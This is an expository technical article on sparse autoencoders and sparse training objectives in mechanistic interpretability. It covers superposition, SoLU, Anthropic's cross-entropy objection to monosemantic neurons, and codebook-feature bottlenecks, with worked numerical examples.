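# Sparse autoencoders used during training to make neural representations more interpretable

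## Polysemantic units, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs because individual neurons are often hard to interpret. They usually fit the SAE to a trained network and leave that network unchanged. Less often, researchers build the same kind of sparse objective or constraint into training or fine-tuning, hoping that the network will form more readable representations in the first place.

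A network processes its input in layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers called an activation vector. In a language model, every layer produces one such vector for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in Arabic script, though the term has no fully satisfactory definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses a working definition of a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and describes this definition as slightly circular.

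### Polysemantic units

A unit is whatever someone is trying to interpret: a neuron, an entry in an SAE's dictionary, or a code in a sparse layer built into the network. It is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) documents a clear case of polysemanticity in a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron fired on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so someone who sees it fire learns little about what the model is processing.

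In the MLP blocks of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models), an activation function acts on each coordinate of the vector separately, which encourages features to line up with single coordinates. The residual stream, the running vector to which every block adds its output, has no such function. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and get a model that behaves identically but has entirely different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues conclude that asking whether a neuron is interpretable makes sense only in MLP layers. An experiment on the residual stream therefore has to look for polysemanticity in units other than single coordinates.

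### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition: a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart:

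$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The network stores a set of features by adding their directions, and a later layer reads feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the stored vector with $d_i$. Suppose only feature 1 is present, at strength 1. The stored vector is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The two wrong readings are interference, which arises because the directions are not at right angles. Here a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the interference and gives the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0.

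If features 1 and 2 are present together, the stored vector is (½, √3/2) and the readings after the ReLU are ½, ½ and 0, so both features show up at half their true strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and the vector is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present.

How well this works depends on how often features coincide. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, exactly one is present on about 13.5% of inputs and two or more on about 0.7%. The network handles single features correctly and makes errors only in the rarer case where features coincide. Elhage and colleagues observed this tradeoff in small networks trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When features were nearly always present, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80%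 of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

Superposition makes individual coordinates polysemantic, meaning that each responds to more than one feature. In the triangle, the first coordinate is 1 for feature 1 and −½ for each of the others, and the second changes with both feature 2 and feature 3. Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues report polysemantic neurons in networks whose activations were too sparse for superposition, which is important for attempts to fix polysemanticity during training.

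### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of many, one can try to recover the directions. An SAE does this with two linear maps. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries, the encoder computes a longer vector $z$ with $m$ entries, and the decoder turns $z$ into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

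Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that latent's direction in the activation space. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' absolute values, weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Without it, a dictionary with more entries than dimensions could reconstruct $x$ in infinitely many ways, and nothing in the loss would favor an interpretable one. SAE papers such as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still give this as the standard form.

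For example, an SAE for the triangle could have three latents with decoder directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, the same three vectors as the rows of its encoder, and zero biases. For the input $x = (1,\,0.2)$, the encoder's dot products are 1.00, −0.33 and −0.67, so the code after the ReLU is $z = (1,\,0,\,0)$. The decoder returns $\hat{x} = 1 \times d_1 = (1,\,0)$. This misses the second coordinate by 0.2, for a squared error of 0.04. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.1 and the loss is 0.14.

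The L1 penalty pushes every active latent below the value that gives the best reconstruction. With the same numbers, if the encoder output 0.95 instead of 1, the reconstruction would be worse, but the loss would fall to 0.1375. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes another problem with the penalty, which is that an SAE can lower it without becoming any sparser by shrinking all its latents and enlarging the decoder directions to match. SAE training usually prevents this by holding each decoder direction at length 1.

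Two common variants avoid the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) applied TopK SAEs to GPT-4. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Its loss penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.

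People find SAE latents easier to interpret than neurons. Bricken and colleagues fitted an SAE with 4,096 latents to their 512-neuron layer, and one of them scored neurons and latents without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form even a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and the team regarded any score above 8 as quite interpretable. He scored samples from the whole range of activation because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their strongest examples alone. Latents can also be less specific when they fire weakly. Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens on which one latent fired strongly but only 25% of those on which it barely fired. Monosemanticity is therefore a matter of degree, and how monosemantic a unit looks can depend on which part of its activation range one samples.

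### Four ways to combine a network with a sparse code

All of this work left the language model's weights unchanged. Sparse codes can also shape a network's weights during training. Methods that do this differ in which weights receive gradients (the values used to update each weight) and in what the later layers receive as input.

| Arrangement | Weights that receive gradients | What later layers read |
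|---|---|---|
| SAE fitted after training (post-hoc SAE) | The SAE's only | The original activation |
| Model and SAE trained together (joint training) | The model's and the SAE's | The original activation, if the SAE loss is only an added term |
| Model fine-tuned around a fixed SAE | The model's, or those of small adapters added to it | The vector that the SAE decodes from its sparse code |
| Sparse bottleneck built into the network | The model's and the bottleneck's | The sparse code, or a vector decoded from it |

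SAEs are normally fitted post hoc, to a model that has already been trained. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes one example, Google's Gemma Scope 2, which provides SAEs and related tools for Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Because the model's weights stay frozen, a post-hoc SAE cannot make any neuron less polysemantic, but it provides a different set of units for describing the same computation. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant called the end-to-end SAE. While this SAE trains, the model's later layers receive its reconstruction, and the loss compares the model's outputs with and without that reconstruction, but training still changes only the SAE.

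In joint training, the gradient of the SAE loss also updates the model, so the model can learn activations that the SAE reconstructs well from a few active features. *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* presents this as regularisation, with the SAE loss as a penalty added to the ordinary training loss. Later layers receive the original activations rather than the SAE's reconstruction, so a model could in principle achieve a low SAE loss while still using information the SAE fails to reconstruct.

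*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reverses the usual order by fine-tuning the model around a fixed SAE. With the SAE inserted into the model, training adjusts only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to bring the model's predictions closer to those of the original model. This adapts the model to the SAE's reconstructions. Because the SAE's dictionary stays fixed, any change in what a latent responds to at the SAE's own layer would have to come from changes earlier in the model.

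A built-in bottleneck is the most thorough approach, because all later computation at that point has to pass through the sparse code and can't use any information the code leaves out. The code is then part of the model, so its readability is a property of the network itself, though each code may still stand for more than one thing.

### What the common scores measure

L0, the average number of latents active on one token, measures only sparsity. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, that an SAE of unlimited width could explain nothing and still reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, by having a separate latent for every possible vector.

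The loss gap measures how much the reconstruction leaves out that the model needs. One runs the model with SAE reconstructions in place of its real activations and records the rise in cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting the next token. Many papers convert this into a fraction, "loss recovered":

$$\frac{CE_{\mathrm{zero}} - CE_{\mathrm{rec}}}{CE_{\mathrm{zero}} - CE_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

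Here $CE_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $CE_{\mathrm{rec}}$ the loss with reconstructions, and $CE_{\mathrm{zero}}$ the loss when zeros replace the activations. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% by this measure. The fraction can make an SAE look better than it is, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but inserting it raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The difference $CE_{\mathrm{rec}} - CE_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is more informative, although *Shaped SAEs* (2026), for instance, still uses the fraction.

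The automated interpretability score comes closest to measuring what a unit means. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description, then uses that description to predict where the latent fires in other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, or in SAEBench the accuracy of the predictions. The description need not name a single concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists scores for latents in an early layer of a small model. Among the first five, the highest score, 0.57, went to a latent that GPT-4 described as firing on the number 5 and more weakly on personal names and some nouns, while a latent for legal terms scored 0.19.

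Sparse probing starts from a concept instead. The tester takes labelled text, such as positive and negative reviews, picks the $k$ latents whose average activity differs most between the two classes, and trains a simple linear classifier on those alone. High accuracy at $k = 1$ means a single latent tracks the concept on that data, but doesn't show what else activates the latent in other text. *Shaped SAEs* uses 36 such yes-or-no tasks, each with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples.

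Sparsity encourages a failure called feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing where a more specific one also represents the general feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words beginning with S but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction contained enough of the "starts with S" direction for the model to still have the first-letter information.

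For example, suppose "short" and "starts with S" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct them with an L1 penalty of 2. One latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs them equally well with a penalty of √2, about 1.41, and reduces L0 from two to one. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. An absorption score counts these gaps in a latent's coverage, so it can reveal a latent that looks monosemantic but is unreliable. It does not detect unrelated meanings in one unit, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of SAEBench, treats it as a test for one specific fault rather than a measure of general quality.

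None of these scores measures how many units are polysemantic. The question about training is whether a network trained or fine-tuned with a sparse objective or constraint has fewer units that respond to unrelated things than the same network trained without it. The units might be the network's own neurons, the latents of an SAE fitted to it afterwards, or the codes in its bottleneck. An improvement in one kind need not carry over to the others; for example, a network could become much easier for an SAE to reconstruct while its neurons stay as polysemantic as before. The answer also depends on whether the evidence is a person's reading of examples from across the activation range, an automated score, or only a better tradeoff between L0 and reconstruction. The drawbacks of sparse training are the extra computation and any worsening of predictions relative to the ordinary model. The loss gap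 does not measure that worsening, because its baseline is the sparsely trained model's own loss, which may already have risen.

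## Sparse activations during training: the argument for them and Anthropic's objection

A post-hoc SAE can't harm the network it describes, but it has to work with whatever representation ordinary training produced. The argument for encouraging sparse activations during training is that this could produce a representation that is easier to take apart. Researchers at Anthropic, where much of the early work on superposition was done, tried several forms of this before 2024 and concluded that sparse activations would not give language models monosemantic neurons.

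### Problems with decomposing a finished model

An SAE splits every activation vector into a reconstruction and an error, $x = \hat{x} + e$. An explanation in terms of latents covers only $\hat{x}$, so it is incomplete if later layers also use information in $e$. Even a very large dictionary can leave such information in $e$. GPT-4's loss rose when Gao and colleagues replaced its activations with reconstructions from their very large SAE.

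Training the model together with the SAE can move the model's activations towards ones that the dictionary reconstructs well. A sparse bottleneck leaves no reconstruction error for later layers to use. Both approaches depend on the model working well without the information the SAE leaves out, or learning to express it through the latents. The model might instead carry that information through a part of the network that has no SAE. Reducing the reconstruction error also doesn't make latents monosemantic, since a latent that represents two unrelated things can still help reconstruct activations well.

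Another worry is that latents may describe the data rather than the model's computation. Suppose a model's activations differ between British and American spelling, but no later layer uses the difference. An SAE could still lower its error by giving spelling a latent, because spelling accounts for some of the variation in the activations. The latent would be monosemantic, but it would not help explain how the model makes its predictions.

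Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description, though they thought that finding similar features in different models suggested that models really are composed of them. They also avoided the more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms, partly because these might recover features that the model could not access. Even a latent that the model does use can be hard to trace. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that SAE latents typically combine a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a full account of how one latent affects another can become too large to use.

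A sparse bottleneck inside the network would avoid this problem, because the network would compute with the same units that people interpret. If the SAE loss is only an extra term in training, however, the latents still only describe the activations.

The argument also assumes that a model's ordinary neurons are a poor basis for tracing its computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly. The neurons in a small circuit could still be polysemantic, so this result doesn't show that they are interpretable. But it weakens the case for changing training just to get small circuits.

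### Activation penalties in toy models

A more ambitious argument for sparse training is that a task can have several solutions with about the same loss, some of them much easier to interpret. Whether this is plausible depends on how much a network gains from superposition. For a small linear network, Elhage and colleagues show that training roughly minimises

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

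Here $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $I_i$ is its importance, meaning how heavily the loss counts errors on that feature. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, which rises as the features' directions overlap. A linear network never does better by representing more features than it has dimensions.

A ReLU changes this by removing negative interference when only one feature is present, as in the triangle, and a negative bias can do the same for small positive interference. The remaining errors come mainly from features that occur together. If every feature becomes half as common, the gain from representing each one halves, but any two features occur together only a quarter as often, so superposition becomes more worthwhile as features become rarer. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on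 loss in simple autoencoders*, later proved upper and lower bounds on the loss in such models, and the bounds are tight when features are very sparse.

Rarer features also make individual neurons more polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When each feature was present in 30% of inputs, every neuron was monosemantic. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. Many features of language are rarer still. For example, language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, who probably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens.

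An L1 penalty on the hidden activations $h$, which adds $\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$ to the loss, discourages superposition. In a layer of two neurons, a feature of strength 1 adds $\lambda$ to the loss if it uses one neuron and $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, or about $1.41\,\lambda$, if it spreads equally over both. The penalty therefore favours features that line up with individual neurons. It also eliminates any feature that lowers the rest of the loss by less than the penalty it adds.

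Elhage and colleagues found that this penalty easily removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss. Some of the drop in polysemantic neurons comes from representing fewer features, so counting those neurons is misleading on its own.

A later experiment suggested that the drawback could be much smaller. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 features into 64 dimensions with a random projection and trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover the original features. Each feature was present in one input in 64, so an average input contained eight. To measure monosemanticity, they switched on one feature at a time and recorded each neuron's response. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if more than 99.9% of its total response across the 512 features came from a single feature.

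Changing only the learning rate produced networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and another five had two. These neurons had negative biases, which probably helped them ignore interference from unrelated features. When the team started all the biases near −1, training reached highly monosemantic solutions even at low learning rates, with comparable loss. An L1 penalty could achieve about the same result, but it hurt performance if it was too strong and left more neurons polysemantic if it was too weak. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that another ordinary training setting, weight decay (which shrinks a network's weights during training), changed the degree of superposition in toy models.

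Jermyn and colleagues' result depends on having enough neurons. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse than the others, and with more than 512 they did better. Even the most monosemantic networks had about 65 highly polysemantic neurons, roughly one for each input dimension. Monosemantic neurons almost disappeared when an average input contained twice as many features as it had dimensions. Wider layers also need more computation, and when the team tried to reduce it by removing connections at random, the loss rose substantially.

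These networks minimised squared error on artificial features. The experiment shows that solutions with equal loss can differ greatly in how interpretable their neurons are, but it doesn't show that such solutions exist for language models.

### Softmax linear units

By then, Anthropic had already tried to make the neurons of real language models more interpretable by changing their activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function in the MLP layers with one they called SoLU:

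$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest numbers. SoLU multiplies each number by its weight. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). So a feature that uses a single neuron keeps its strength, while one spread over many neurons loses most of it. SoLU discourages superposition through the architecture, without adding a penalty to the loss.

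On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, as expected if ordinary models rely on superposition. The team recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size, directly after SoLU. SoLU models of every size tested then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

To compare interpretability, members of the team examined neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 snippets of text on which it fired strongly. They marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable with the usual activation function, compared with about 60% with SoLU.

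In the 64-layer model, which had about 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The team looked at 60 neurons from each model, so the difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance. They also tested a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, and its share was about halfway between the other two. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the LayerNorm.

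The LayerNorm also made superposition possible again. Its output doesn't depend on the overall size of the input vector, so it is the same for (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1) as for (3, 1, 3, 1). SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but if no stronger feature is present, the LayerNorm enlarges it again before it reaches later layers.

One researcher looked for signs of superposition in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand examples, some taken before the LayerNorm and some after it, by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm. The check was informal and he knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after, but the team thought the effect too striking to be an artefact. They also took the recovery in performance as circumstantial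 evidence for superposition, since it came with a change that let models use superposition again.

Raters could not have detected any of this, because they saw only a neuron's strongest examples, from before the LayerNorm. The team later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest examples, especially in a network designed to make strong activations clean. SoLU gave small and medium-sized models more neurons whose strongest activations have a simple explanation, but it remains unclear whether it gave them fewer polysemantic neurons.

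### The cross-entropy objection

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic describe several later attempts to force sparse activations during training with stronger constraints. Some models had one-hot activations, in which only one neuron in a layer can fire at a time. This prevents superposition because features can't have overlapping directions, but many neurons were still polysemantic. The team had expected monosemantic models to be possible and, despite performing badly, useful for research. They instead concluded that the approach was "more fundamentally non-viable".

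Anthropic traced the problem to cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is zero when $p$ is 1 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. A model can therefore do better by making vague predictions for many features than by making exact predictions for a few and ignoring the rest.

For example, suppose that features A and B are equally common and that each determines the next token. The model has one neuron to distinguish them, which can only be on or off. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model can predict A's token with certainty, for a loss of zero. When B is present, the neuron is off, and the model falls back on a default prediction that gives B's token a probability of 1/1000. The average loss, in the natural-logarithm units called nats, is

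$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1000 \approx 3.45$$

If the neuron fires for both features and the model gives each token a probability of ½, the loss is always $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. The polysemantic neuron has a fifth of the loss of the monosemantic one, even though superposition is impossible with a single neuron.

If A and B were the only possible inputs, the model could predict B's token whenever the neuron was off, and the monosemantic neuron would have a loss of zero. A default prediction of 1/1000 makes sense only if the neuron is also off for a lot of other text.

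Bricken and colleagues' own example doesn't need this assumption. They use four equally common features, only one of which is present at a time, and let the model make the best possible prediction both when the neuron is on and when it is off. The table gives their two cases, with an added last column for the squared error of the same predictions, where the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others.

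| The neuron fires for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | A: 1 | B, C, D: ⅓ each | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | ¾ × ⅔ = 0.50 |
| A and B | A, B: ½ each | C, D: ½ each | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.50 |

Cross-entropy loss is lower for the polysemantic neuron than for the monosemantic one, while squared error is the same for both. Bricken and colleagues likewise argue that with squared error, polysemantic and monosemantic solutions may do equally well, and that the monosemantic one may do better if some features are more important than others.

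In the two-feature example, suppose A now makes up 70% of the cases and B 30%. A neuron that fires only for A has a squared error of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for a polysemantic neuron that fires for both. With cross-entropy, the polysemantic neuron still has a much lower loss, 0.61 compared with 2.07. Ignoring B would give the lower cross-entropy only if B made up less than about 0.27% of the cases. The difference arises because the squared error of a prediction can never exceed 2, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit.

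Bricken and colleagues did not believe that architectural changes could make language models fully monosemantic, because these models are trained on cross-entropy. This was one of their reasons for using post-hoc SAEs, which minimise squared error and so avoid this problem.

### Larger dictionaries

In each of these examples, the model has too few units to tell all the features apart. With a second neuron, the two-feature model could give each feature its own and reach a loss of zero, so a polysemantic neuron couldn't lower its loss any further. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to make the general point that features can't each have their own neuron if there are more features than neurons. A sparse bottleneck can have a dictionary much wider than the layer it replaces. If that dictionary has enough units for each feature to have its own,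 the cross-entropy objection no longer applies.

If the model has fewer units than features, the number of polysemantic units depends on the size of the shortfall. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common features, only one is present at a time, and exactly one unit fires on each input. The model could share its units among the features as evenly as possible, or it could give as many features as possible their own unit and assign all the others to one remaining unit.

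| Units | Loss with even sharing (nats) | Polysemantic units with even sharing | Loss with one leftover unit (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.69 | 500 | 3.11 |
| 900 | 0.14 | 100 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cross-entropy favours having features share units until there is a unit for each, but a larger dictionary still helps because fewer units need to be shared. Merging two rare features adds less to the loss than merging two common ones. A dictionary that is slightly too small could therefore be monosemantic on most text and mix features mainly in units that seldom fire, which anyone sampling only frequently active units would miss. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a related result from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), in which a network with limited capacity does best by mixing its less important features.

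Nobody knows how many units would be enough for a language model. The number is probably very large, because so many people, places and phrases occur less than once in a million tokens. The computation required may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because a model could in principle skip computation for inactive units. Elhage and colleagues consider the extreme case in which only active neurons require computation. One could then split any polysemantic neuron into a separate neuron for each of its features without adding computation, and superposition would probably no longer be the best solution. They mention mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some blocks of neurons on each input, as a partial step towards this case, but they doubt that hardware would allow anything close to it.

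Having enough units removes the incentive to mix features, but it doesn't prevent mixing. Suppose a model has six units for six features that never occur together. It could give each feature its own unit, or it could use only four of the units and represent each feature by a different pair, since four units form six pairs. Both codes identify every feature, so both have a cross-entropy of zero, but in the second code every unit in use responds to three features. A penalty on the number of active units would favour the first code, which needs one active unit instead of two. A rule that allows up to two active units would not favour either.

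*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that a network's initial weights can lead to polysemantic neurons even when it has enough capacity to avoid them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the same work found sparse regularisation could also cause polysemanticity. A sparsity penalty therefore can't guarantee monosemantic units, even in a sufficiently large dictionary.

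Squared error isn't a complete answer either, because an SAE whose dictionary is too small can reduce it by merging features that often occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) analyses this in a simplified setting where concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and each latent writes a plain sum of one or more of them. The paper derives exact conditions for the case of two latents and three concepts.

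For example, suppose that concept 1 occurs alone on 10% of inputs, concepts 1 and 2 occur together on 30%, concept 3 occurs alone on 20%, and the remaining inputs contain none. Each concept that the SAE misses or wrongly adds contributes 1 to the squared error. Latents for concepts 1 and 3 miss concept 2 on 30% of inputs, so their average error is 0.3. The best monosemantic pair, for concepts 1 and 2, has an average error of 0.2 because it misses concept 3. If one latent instead represents concepts 1 and 2 together and the other represents concept 3, the only error comes from the 10% of inputs where concept 1 occurs alone, so the average is 0.1. This polysemantic dictionary has the lowest error and needs fewer active latents than the best monosemantic pair.

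If the three concepts never occur together and each is present on 20% of inputs, separate latents have an error of 0.2 because they leave out one concept. Using one latent to write two concepts at once raises the error to 0.4, because one of the two is wrong whenever either is present. An SAE that could scale the merged latent down to half strength would also reach 0.2, a tie like the one in the four-feature table. So cross-entropy can favour merging features that never occur together, while squared error mainly favours merging features that often do.

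Mencattini and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data. One had three latents for four concepts, with at most two latents active at a time. It was nearly monosemantic at first, but training turned its latents towards mixtures of concepts, which reduced the error below what any monosemantic dictionary could achieve with the same number of active latents. In a larger test with 20 concepts, penalizing polysemanticity led to either more active latents or a larger error.

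They conclude that changing the SAE's architecture or optimiser can't reduce polysemanticity without a tradeoff, and that avoiding the tradeoff would require changing the training data. This holds for the best possible SAE under their assumptions, which they don't claim real activations satisfy. Joint training changes the SAE's training data, because the model's activations change, but it doesn't change how often concepts occur together in the text. Merging concepts could therefore still help when the dictionary is too small.

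How strongly Anthropic's objection applies depends on which loss trains the units. In a sparse bottleneck, cross-entropy trains the codes, so the objection applies directly to them whenever there are fewer codes than features. If the SAE loss is only an added term, squared error trains the latents, and the objection applies to the model's own neurons instead. The model usually has far fewer neurons than features, so joint training could produce cleaner latents while most of the neurons stay polysemantic.

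## Codebook features: fine-tuning a model through a sparse bottleneck

A sparse bottleneck with enough units could avoid the cross-entropy objection, but a language model would have to keep working with only a few of those units active at a time. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) tested whether transformers of up to 410 million parameters could do this. They inserted new layers into trained models and fine-tuned the models with these layers in place. Each layer replaces an activation with the sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned list called a codebook.

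### How a codebook layer works

The layer compares its input, an activation vector $a$, with every code $c_i$. It uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert}$$

It then keeps the $k$ codes with the highest similarity, a set $S$, and passes on their sum:

$$\hat{a} = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

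The similarities decide which codes enter the sum but don't weight them. For example, suppose that $k = 2$ and the codebook has three codes, $c_1 = (2, 0)$, $c_2 = (0, 1)$ and $c_3 = (-1, 1)$. (The real models also apply a LayerNorm before the comparison, which this example leaves out.)

| Activation | Similarity to $c_1$ | Similarity to $c_2$ | Similarity to $c_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
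| (2, 1) | 0.89 | 0.45 | −0.32 | $c_1 + c_2$ = (2, 1) |
| (1, 2) | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.32 | $c_1 + c_2$ = (2, 1) |
| (−1, 2) | −0.45 | 0.89 | 0.95 | $c_2 + c_3$ = (−1, 2) |

The first two activations produce the same output, so later layers can't distinguish them. An SAE with latents for the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) could distinguish them, because its latents would have the values 2 and 1 for the first activation and 1 and 2 for the second.

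A transformer layer consists of an MLP block and several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Tamkin and colleagues put a codebook on the output of each attention head, each MLP block, or both. If only the attention heads have codebooks, the MLP blocks still add ordinary dense vectors to the residual stream, which later layers also take as input. The neurons inside an MLP block come before its codebook, so the method doesn't force them to be sparse or monosemantic.

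Training has to get around the discrete choice of codes. A tiny change in $a$ usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the exact gradient is zero and earlier layers would learn nothing through the codebook. The team used a standard approximation called the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if the layer had passed its input on unchanged. The chosen codes also receive gradients, and the other codes receive none. The full loss is

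$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat{a},\, \mathrm{sg}(a)\big), \qquad \lambda = 1$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy for predicting each token $x_i$ from the tokens before it. The second is the mean squared error between the layer's output and its input. It stops the codes from growing, which cosine similarity alone would not do. The stop-gradient, sg, treats $a$ as a constant, so this term moves the codes towards the activations without changing the activations. The model's own weights are therefore trained only to predict text through the bottleneck, whereas in joint training the SAE's reconstruction error changes them too. The team found that the stop-gradient was important for preserving the model's abilities.

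### On/off codes and graded latents

Tamkin and colleagues argue that codes are easier to interpret than SAE latents because a code is either on or off, while a latent's strength can vary. A latent value of 0.52 might mean that the feature is weakly present, or it might reflect uncertainty about whether the feature is present at all. A single direction can also represent several features at different strengths. For example, if a latent has value $x$, a later layer could compute $x$, $2x-1$ and $5x-7$. The first is the largest when $x$ is below 1, the second when it is between 1 and 2, and the third when it is above 2, so low, medium and high values could act as three different features.

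An on/off code can't do this, and it has no weak activations that a reader might overlook. But it can still fire for several unrelated things. A graded property such as sentiment needs several codes, with either a different code for each level or a different number of codes active at each level. The layer also activates exactly $k$ codes on every token, so some may fire only to reach that number. Tamkin and colleagues suggest letting $k$ vary with the input.

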